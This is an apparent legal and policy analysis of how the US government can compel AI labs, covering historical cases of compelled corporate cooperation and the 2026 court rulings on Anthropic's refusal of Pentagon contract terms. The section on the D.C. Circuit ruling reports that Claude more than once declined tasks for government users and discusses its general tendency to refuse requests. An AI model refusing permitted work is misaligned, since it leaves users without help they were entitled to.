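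In March 2020, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it had not sold before. This is only a partial precedent for compelling an unwilling AI lab, because GM was already preparing to make ventilators and did not fight the order in court. The Act also excludes employment contracts from priority orders, so an order would bind the lab, but the engineers who knew how to do the work could resign.

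The government would have the least legal support if it tried to make a lab train an entirely new model. It could use its Title I power to allocate materials, services and facilities, which might cover a lab's computers. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that the government has barely used this power since the Korean War. A judge would have little precedent to follow. In recent years, the Supreme Court has also required clear authority from Congress before letting agencies decide questions of great economic and political importance.

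So the Pentagon might well be able to use the Act to get an existing model on terms the lab dislikes. It probably could not use the Act to get a substantially different model from a lab prepared to sue, though threatening to invoke it could still work on a lab that was not prepared to sue.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export goods, software and technology. The department's regulations also count releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the June 2026 order to Anthropic covered foreign nationals living in America as well as those abroad.

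Normally a company checks a public list to see whether its product needs a licence. An is-informed letter works differently:

1. Officials decide that a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching a prohibited use or user, such as a foreign military.
2. They write to one company, naming the product and the exports that now need a licence.
3. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, even if the product is on no public list.
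4. The company may apply for a licence, which the department can grant, refuse or grant with conditions.

The department does not have to invite comments first, and a rival that makes a similar product may remain free to export it.

A lab could question whether the Act covers access to a model. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, and the Commerce Department has long advised that using software on someone else's server is generally not an export of that software. But this would be difficult to test in court, because Congress exempted decisions under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A lab would have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that a decision was unreasonable.

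The regulations generally do not cover software that a company has published for anyone to download. Officials who want to control a model's weights therefore need to act before the lab releases them.

### Two supply chain laws

The government can also stop buying from a lab. Officials can let a contract expire or choose another supplier without a special law, but they need one to formally exclude a company as a security risk. Two statutes allow such exclusions, and they define the risk differently.

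| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary and the secretaries of the armed services | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
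| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or degrade the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or manipulate the product or the information on it |
| Purchases covered | National security systems | Information technology and telecoms products more generally |
| Warning to the supplier | None required | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| Court review | None if the secretary limits disclosure of the decision | Petition to the federal appeals court in Washington |

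Both definitions fit a foreign company that might hide a backdoor in its equipment. They are a much poorer fit for a lab that openly refuses certain uses, because a published contract term is neither hidden nor obviously malicious. The government's better argument is that a supplier able to change or withdraw its model might fail the military during an operation. "Any person" in the 41 U.S.C. 4713 definition plainly includes an American company, while "an adversary" in 10 U.S.C. 3252 may not. Anthropic has challenged designations under both laws, in separate courts.

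Both laws also require the official to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. This finding is hard to justify because the Pentagon could usually switch to another lab. Neither law lets the government forbid private companies to use a supplier's product in work unrelated to federal contracts.

### Safety reviews and state laws

An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release, but it gives officials no power to block a model. Officials who want more than a lab offers have to ask for it, as they reportedly did with OpenAI over GPT-5.6, or find a statute that lets them require it. Still, a lab might hesitate to decline a review by a government that also awards contracts and issues export licences.

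Some states have made parts of a lab's safety commitments binding. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires a developer with revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, applies from 2027 and imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

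These laws leave the content of the framework mostly to the lab. Under SB 53, a lab may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may also redact details to protect national security. A valid federal order would override a lab's framework if the two conflicted, because federal law overrides state law. SB 53 would at least help outsiders notice that a lab had changed its promises.

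The White House and many Republicans in Congress want to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. Republican lawmakers circulated new language to block enforcement that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The following month Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, because an executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute.

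In June 2026 the White House offered to support laws on children's online safety, digital replicas of people and age checks if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). That month the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft that would override state laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into statute (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

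By early December, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, though they think a federal standard could follow. An override without an equivalent federal duty would make the labs' frameworks voluntary again.

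The formal penalties for disobedience vary as much as they do in China:

| Duty | Source | Heaviest stated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over foreigners' communications | Section 702 directive | Contempt of court, with no fixed maximum |
| Keep a national security letter secret | 18 U.S.C. 1510 | Five years in prison, if the aim was to obstruct an investigation |
| Accept a priority order | Defense Production Act | $10,000 and a year in prison |
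| Obtain an export licence | Export Control Reform Act | $1 million per violation, and 20 years in prison for individuals |
| Follow a published safety framework | SB 53 | $1 million per violation |

An executive would risk far more by ignoring an is-informed letter under export law than by refusing a priority order. Export law is therefore the more serious threat to executives, even though it can only be used to stop a lab from supplying a model.

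### What limits these powers

Officials need a statute to compel a private company to do anything. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike, because Congress had not authorised it. In February 2026 the Court held that a 1977 emergency powers law did not authorise Trump's tariffs. A lab that received a demand no statute authorised would have a strong case if it was willing to sue.

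The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a lab for its opinions and may also limit what they can make it write. Several appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, so a lab could argue that an order to retrain its model is compelled speech. The argument is untested, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's answers count as the speech of the company that trained it.

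The Fifth Amendment guarantees fair procedure and requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. A lab could invoke the amendment if the government designated it a security risk without giving it a chance to respond. If officials lawfully took a copy of the lab's weights, the lab would be entitled to payment but might not be able to get the weights back.

Judges are less willing to second-guess the government on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The justices gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about what China might do with Americans' data. A lab disputing the government's claims about its model's dangers would know the technology better than the judge or the officials, but the government could show the judge classified evidence that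 the lab's lawyers might never see.

Secrecy weakens outside scrutiny most in surveillance cases. The surveillance court usually hears only from the government, and the government classifies its orders. In a letter that became public on 30 April 2026, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked for the March order on Section 702 to be published within 15 days, but it was still secret in early December. A company can contest a directive and win, as the data centre company did in 2022. The public learned of that ruling only in August 2023, when the government released a copy of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* with redactions that included the company's name. In April 2024 Congress changed the definition on which the company had won.

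## Cases of compelled cooperation in court records and declassified files

The fullest records of how companies respond to government demands concern email, video calls and phones, and most predate ChatGPT. In 2004, Chinese state security asked Yahoo's Beijing office for a user's data, and Yahoo complied almost at once. When US intelligence made demands of its American parent company in 2007, Yahoo fought them through two courts.

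### Yahoo and Shi Tao

Shi Tao was an editor at a newspaper in Changsha, in central China. On 20 April 2004 a superior read out parts of a top-secret Party notice at a staff meeting and told everyone not to take notes. Shi took notes anyway and emailed them that night from a Yahoo account to the editor of a democracy website in New York.

State security officers emailed Yahoo China to ask who held the account. Its staff asked for a formal order, and on 22 April the officers hand-delivered one stamped by the Beijing State Security Bureau. Yahoo's lawyers in Beijing checked it and approved the release of registration details, log-in records and some email content. Yahoo described these events to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data, Hong Kong, which published the description in *The Disclosure of Email Subscriber's Personal Data by Email Service Provider* (2007).

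The officers do not seem to have made an explicit threat. Yahoo's Chinese lawyers advised that refusal might count as obstruction, which carried up to three years in prison. The commissioner consulted two experts on Chinese law, who disagreed about whether refusal alone was obstruction, much as Tanner and Daum later disagreed about the intelligence law. He still accepted that the company had genuinely feared prosecution, which suggests that even an unclear penalty can be enough to secure cooperation.

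The court sentenced Shi to ten years after a closed trial. The verdict, which a US congressional commission translated as *Changsha Intermediate People's Court's Written Judgment* (2005), lists account data from Yahoo's Hong Kong company as the fourth item of evidence. The data linked the email to a telephone line at the newspaper. The judges also had a notebook that Shi's wife had given to state security, his colleagues' testimony and his confession, so they might well have convicted him without Yahoo's data. Reporters Without Borders publicised the passage about Yahoo in September 2005, according to the commission's *Yahoo Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence*.

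Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, wrongly told Congress in 2006 that the company had known nothing about the nature of the investigation. The order mentioned the suspected provision of state secrets to foreign entities, and a Yahoo employee who helped prepare Callahan's testimony had a copy, according to Lantos (2007), who chaired the House foreign affairs committee. In *China and the Internet*, the American rights group Dui Hua says it obtained copies of the police documents in July 2007 and judged them most likely authentic.

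Yahoo would not show the order to Hong Kong's commissioner. Its Chinese lawyers had advised that papers from a criminal investigation might be state secrets, and that it had to treat papers as secret when in doubt. So the company could not safely prove that officials had compelled it to cooperate.

### Zoom's liaison officer

Zoom is a Californian company with hundreds of engineers in China. In December 2020 US prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, who handled Zoom's contacts with Chinese police and security agencies, with conspiring to harass dissidents and misuse their identities (U.S. Department of Justice, *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*). In 2023 they added six police officers, two CAC officials and a civilian as defendants. All ten were at large when prosecutors announced the wider charges (*Eight Chinese Government Officials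 Charged with Directing Employee*). Most of the following is therefore the FBI's untested account, from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amended Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrants*.

In May 2018 CAC officials asked Zoom to end the meetings of a Chinese dissident in New York. Zoom staff moved them to a slow server, hoping poor service would drive the dissident away. In June they blocked about 15 related accounts. The CAC complained in July anyway, and on 8 September 2019 China blocked Zoom.

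Zoom's multinational customers could no longer reach their Chinese offices and pressed the company to fix it. The chief executive flew to China in October, and Zoom submitted a "rectification plan". According to Zoom's *Our Perspective on the DOJ Complaint* (2020), the plan included a named contact for the police and the transfer of Chinese users' data to China. It also proposed technology, which Zoom says it never built, to detect illegal meetings. China lifted the block on 17 November, after ten weeks.

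In April 2020 Jin told a colleague that officials now wanted Zoom to be able to end a meeting within one minute of a demand. Jin understood this to cover meetings that users in America held about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 4 June 1989. The Ministry of State Security also asked Zoom to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Yahoo had received a stamped order, whereas Jin wrote that officers preferred phone calls and visits, and that they let him check their identification but would not leave a copy.

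Zoom's chief legal officer cut off the Chinese staff's access to American customers' data. Jin then asked colleagues in the United States to get the data for him, and some did. Prosecutors allege that before the 2020 anniversary, Jin and others invented evidence of terrorism and child abuse in the planned meetings so that American managers would shut the meetings down. If this is true, Chinese officials used one employee to get what Zoom's lawyers were trying to restrict. An AI lab with engineers in two countries could have the same problem, whatever its headquarters had decided.

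ChinaFile's *China's Zoom Bomb* recounts that Axios broke the story in June 2020. Zoom then admitted that it had ended three meetings and suspended or closed accounts in Hong Kong and the United States, which it restored. It later acknowledged that Jin had shared individual users' data, or told others to share it, and that fewer than ten of those users were outside China.

Beijing had leverage over Zoom because it controlled access to the Chinese market. It has used the same leverage on other foreign companies, according to Human Rights Watch's *How Zoom Violated Its Own Terms of Service to Access China's Market* (2020), which cites Apple's removal of hundreds of censorship-evasion apps from its Chinese store.

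### Yahoo in the secret court

In 2007 the US government sent Yahoo directives under the Protect America Act, the forerunner of Section 702, requiring it to help with surveillance of foreign targets without individual warrants. Yahoo refused, arguing mainly that this violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled against Yahoo on 25 April 2008.

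Yahoo still did not comply, and asked the court to suspend the order while it appealed. The government responded by asking the court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week (U.S. Department of Justice, *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, released in 2014). At that rate, the fine would total $26 million after four weeks and $7.2 billion after twelve, about Yahoo's revenue for all of 2008, as the NZ Herald calculated.

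The court refused to suspend the order, and Yahoo began to comply before anyone fined it. The appeal court upheld the directives on 22 August. If the fine the government requested had run from mid-May until then, Yahoo would have owed roughly $30 billion. Yahoo could appeal, but it could not afford to keep refusing while it did so. In the government's defence, officials asked for the fine only after Yahoo had lost in court and still refused to comply.

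The hearing was also unequal because the government filed a classified appendix that Yahoo's lawyers could not see. The lawyers held security clearances and asked for a version redacted to their level, but the judge did not order one, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2014).

In January 2009 the appeal court published its opinion without Yahoo's name. An official had marked the contempt motion as classified until May 2033. In June 2013, after former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, Yahoo asked the court to release its file. Three years of argument over redactions followed (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*). Yahoo published some 1,500 pages in September 2014 and more in 2016.

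Yahoo faced different risks in China and the United States, so its different responses don't show that it cared more about its American customers. In China, its employees might have gone to prison, and Yahoo's executives told Congress that they could not ask local staff to refuse a lawful demand (JURIST, *Yahoo! defends China user data handover at US House hearing*, 2007). In the United States, the company risked losing money, and only after a judge had heard its objections. Yahoo also had more to object to in the American demand, which covered many accounts rather than one in a named criminal case.

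### What the PRISM slides left out

Snowden's documents included slides about PRISM, the programme through which the National Security Agency obtained communications from American internet companies. The slides listed nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple, with the date collection from each began. One slide described collection "directly from the servers" of the companies, but the companies denied this. A federal privacy watchdog later explained that the government sends a company identifiers such as email addresses, and the company must hand over the messages linked to them.

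The PRISM slides list a date for each of nine companies. Yahoo's, 12 March 2008, cannot be the day it agreed to help, because more than six weeks later the government was asking a court to punish it for not complying. The slides proved that the programme existed and roughly which companies it covered, but they did not show that Yahoo had gone to court, and they don't rule out quieter objections from other companies.

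Yahoo's defeat probably also made other companies less likely to refuse later. With the court's permission, officials showed papers from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. A company that read them would have seen that Yahoo had spent months making the best available argument and lost.

### Lavabit and Apple

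Lavabit was a small encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users, including Edward Snowden. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order for data on who was contacting one account and when. When the owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, the government demanded the private encryption keys that protected every user's traffic. Prosecutors rejected his offer to collect the one user's data himself, and he handed over the keys on paper, in type so small that the FBI called it illegible. A judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy.

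Levison handed over Lavabit's encryption keys after two days in contempt and closed the email service on 8 August 2013, telling users that he could not legally explain why. The court unsealed much of the file that October. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding because Levison had not properly raised his main objections in the lower court, so it never decided whether the government may demand a key that decrypts every user's email. The government kept the target's name secret until 2016, when a redaction error left Snowden's email address in a released document.

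In December 2015 a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI could not unlock an iPhone that one of them had used. On 16 February 2016 a judge ordered Apple under the All Writs Act to write software that would disable the phone's limits on guessing the passcode. Apple's chief executive published a letter of refusal within hours. The company argued that no statute allowed the order, that writing the software would take six to ten people up to four weeks, and that forcing it to write code violated the First Amendment.

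The day before the March hearing, the government asked for a delay, and a week later it said an outside party had opened the phone. In 2018, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI unit that located the outside party had begun looking for help only days before the department went to court. A judge in Brooklyn had already refused to make Apple help in a similar case. Apple faced no penalty for refusing to help.

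### What refusal cost, and how long it stayed hidden

The three American companies all refused to cooperate. Yahoo eventually gave in and stayed in business, Lavabit gave in and shut down, and Apple held out until the government no longer needed its help. Unlike the other two, Apple had the advantage of a public case from the first day.

Neither Chinese file contains an outright refusal. Yahoo asked for the proper paperwork. Zoom did much of what officials wanted, but too slowly for them, and lost its Chinese service for ten weeks. The best-known refusal came in 2010, when Google stopped censoring its Chinese search engine, moved the service to Hong Kong and gave up most of its mainland business. Foreign companies can leave in this way, but DeepSeek has no comparable place to move to.

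| Case | Demand began | Outsiders learned of it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo and Shi Tao | April 2004 | September 2005 | Rights groups obtained the verdict |
| Zoom | May 2018 | June 2020 | Axios reported the blocked accounts |
| Yahoo in the secret court | 2007 | The company's name in 2013, the threatened fine in 2014 | Snowden's leaks, then Yahoo's own motion |
| Lavabit | June 2013 | October 2013 | The court unsealed the file |
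| Apple | February 2016 | The same day | Apple's letter |

An American case stayed secret the longest, but the public eventually got both sides' briefs and the judges' reasons. Yahoo's cooperation appeared in Shi Tao's verdict only as one item in a list of evidence. Much of what outsiders learned later came from American hearings, a Hong Kong regulator and a California lawsuit that Yahoo settled in November 2007, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Shi Tao*. Another Chinese verdict involving Yahoo, against the dissident Wang Xiaoning, was an exhibit in that lawsuit (Justia, *Xiaoning et al v. Yahoo! Inc, et al*, 2007).

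The Chinese cases came to public attention because each involved a foreign company. A Chinese court produced the first record of what Yahoo had done, and the case became a scandal because Yahoo was American. No Chinese record has surfaced in Zoom's case. American prosecutors could read Zoom's internal messages because its headquarters were in California, and they could not have read Tencent's in the same way.

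### Warrants for chatbot conversations

Police now request users' conversations from AI labs, much as they requested emails from Yahoo. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known warrant for a ChatGPT user's prompts. Homeland Security investigators were looking for the administrator of a child abuse site, who had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the user from those prompts, and the company complied. OpenAI reported receiving 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosing information from 132 accounts.

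Prosecutors can sometimes obtain a user's AI material without the lab's involvement. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York let prosecutors read material that a fraud defendant had written with Claude and that agents had found on his devices. The judge rejected his claim of legal privilege, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to disclose data to the authorities.

The largest demand came from a copyright lawsuit. In May 2025 a magistrate judge hearing the New York Times's case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. OpenAI objected publicly and lost, and had to keep complying until late September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld this in January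 2026. The government was not a party to the case, but the court still overrode OpenAI's promise to its users to erase deleted chats within 30 days.

No comparable Chinese order for chatbot conversations seems to be public, and nobody abroad can subpoena the Chinese labs to find out whether any have been issued.

### Missing cases, and the difference between data and a model

Prosecutors in the Brooklyn case told the judge that Apple had helped get data off locked phones at least 70 times since 2008. Disputes that reach court, such as the San Bernardino case, can hide this routine help and make it seem that Apple usually refused.

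Ownership similarly distorts the Chinese record. In October 2005 Yahoo sold its Chinese business to Alibaba, which now runs one of China's main AI labs. Alibaba also took over the records of the Shi Tao case. In 2007 Dui Hua counted four cases in which Yahoo's Beijing office had given information to the police, all from before the sale. It is much more likely that outsiders could no longer see such cases than that police stopped asking for information.

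These cases also mostly involve user data, which is easier to hand over than a model. An email record already exists, concerns one person and usually serves one investigation. A government with a lab's weights could run the model on its own computers for years, for purposes the lab forbids. It might also need the lab's engineers to adapt the model, and none of these companies was forced to provide that kind of continuing help.

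The closest parallels to demands on AI labs are the government's demands for Lavabit's encryption keys, which already existed and exposed every user, and for Apple software that did not exist. The government obtained only the keys. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since Lavabit lost partly on procedure and no appeals court ruled on Apple's case. The Justice Department connected the two in a footnote to its March 2016 brief, which cited the Lavabit ruling and suggested that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key instead of writing the software. An official who wanted a lab to retrain its model could similarly suggest that it hand over the weights instead.

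## The court rulings on Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon

The American court cases of the 2000s and 2010s concerned emails, encryption keys and phone software. In 2026, two courts ruled on Anthropic's refusal to change the terms under which the military used its model.

In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI won similar agreements that summer. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had passed 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of it undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

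### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. By January 2026 its terms for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

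The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the dispute was partly about whether the law was a sufficient limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) took a similar view in court. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough.

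The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said his other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger.

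Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

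The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Anthropic's models immediately, and the personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days, and the agency that looks after nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, after the announcement, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, his under secretary for research. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered Pentagon units to remove Claude within 180 days. Lin dates the order to 5 March, and the appeals court dates it to 6 March.

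### Two lawsuits

Hegseth had invoked both supply chain laws, and a company can challenge the broader one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two suits on 9 March. It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the two social media orders before Lin in San Francisco.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
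|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The 3252 designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors | The 4713 designation |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: blocked all three | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
| Final ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
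| Late notice to Anthropic | Violated due process | Lawful in the circumstances, and any error was harmless |
| Can an open usage restriction make a lab a supply chain risk? | Not under 3252 | Yes, under 4713 |

The D.C. Circuit cited the war then under way as one reason for its April order. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict. The same three judges heard the full case in May.

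### Why Lin found retaliation

A government that punishes a company for its speech violates the First Amendment unless it can show that it would have taken the same action without the speech. The Justice Department argued that the government would have, because the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's contract terms, not its opinions.

Lin rejected this because of when the penalties came and what officials said about them. The two restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon gave Anthropic security clearances and praised its work. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the talks had reached the press. The penalties came one day after Amodei's public statement, and the posts announcing them attacked the company's "arrogance", rhetoric and ideology. Michael's memo also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk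 had grown.

Lin also relied on the government's own filing, in which the Justice Department said the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. She reasoned that, in that case, accepting the clause would not have spared Anthropic the penalties, so refusing it cannot have caused them. The argument is clever but perhaps not decisive, because the government could answer that the refusal made officials fear tampering in the first place.

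Courts give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as a customer, and the Justice Department claimed that latitude here. Lin replied that a customer can cancel a contract, but that forbidding other companies to trade with Anthropic is an exercise of sovereign power. The government could hardly defend the ban. Its lawyer told her that Hegseth had no legal authority beyond the statute's purchasing powers, according to Lawfare's notes of the hearing.

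Lin held that due process required giving Anthropic a chance to respond before the government barred it from federal work and publicly labelled it a danger. An earlier hearing might have changed the outcome because Michael's main fear, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, was mistaken. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it.

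Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and that the record contained no discussion of any milder measures the Pentagon had considered. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against a few agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

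Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The case depended on the part of section 4713 that covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny its use. Katsas gave the words their ordinary meanings, under which to manipulate is to arrange or control something skilfully and to deny is to decline to allow. He reasoned that because Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, it manipulates Claude in a way that denies a function to the user.

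The court accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic's answer that it has no kill switch did not help it much here. Katsas focused on the next version of the model rather than the installed copy, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". With each new version, the lab can again shape what the model will refuse. Katsas had made the point at the May argument, saying that the AI of three months later would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

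The majority also pointed to times when restrictions had got in the way. Claude had more than once declined tasks for government users, and an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad. Press reports in the record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The court thought these episodes left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

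Lin had looked at similar evidence and found it weak. The only case of refused prompts she discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the one for national security users, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon, before any penalty, that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. Lin found that the two disputed restrictions were purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Pentagon systems. If she is right, Katsas's argument about training applies much better to Claude's general tendency to refuse requests than to the two disputed clauses.

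One fact in the record favours the Pentagon. Michael said in a declaration that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its restrictions. Lin read this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander could reasonably see it as a phone call he might have to make in the middle of a battle.

The majority accepted a "clean break" over milder measures because those would have meant examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. The Pentagon had claimed urgency to skip the advance notice that the law normally requires. The court thought any mistake harmless, since Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June.

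### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read the verb "manipulate" in isolation. It comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding functions, and the words "or otherwise" suggest more of the same kind. She concluded that the law concerns deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception, and that its legislative history supports this reading. She wrote that the law was not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

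The statute's wording partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that it chose not to require malice for the others. But ordinary licence terms fit oddly in a list that starts with sabotage. Henderson's argument from consequences is stronger. Under the majority's definition, a lab that openly enforces any restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses a certainty of manipulation, not just a risk of it. Whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

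Republican presidents appointed all three judges, so her dissent did not follow party lines. Trump appointed the two in the majority. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes that President George H. W. Bush appointed her and that she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing.

### Whether the rulings can both be right

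The two rulings are compatible in how they read the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because that section defines supply chain risk more narrowly than the statute before the D.C. Circuit. An open usage restriction can therefore be a supply chain risk under the broader statute but not under section 3252.

The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Lin was judging a wider set of actions, including a ban on private trade unrelated to Pentagon software, and one could think that ban vindictive but the exclusion from Pentagon systems justified. But she also held the 3252 designation retaliatory, and both designations rested mainly on Michael's memo. He had listed Anthropic's contract terms, its conduct in the talks, its statements to the press and its questions about the secret operation. Lin gave the most weight to the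 press statements, while the D.C. Circuit gave the most to the contract terms.

The best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's ruling is Hegseth's January instruction, which applied to every AI supplier. It explains why the Pentagon would stop buying from a lab that refused the clause, but it does less to explain why the Pentagon also needed a security finding, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. The majority answered that contractors had built Claude into their own products for the military, so ending one contract would not have removed it.

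### Supporters, critics and the petition

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one supported the government. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and the free-market Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation backed the company. Alan Rozenshtein, who found arguments on both sides in his analysis of the Defense Production Act, also backed it.

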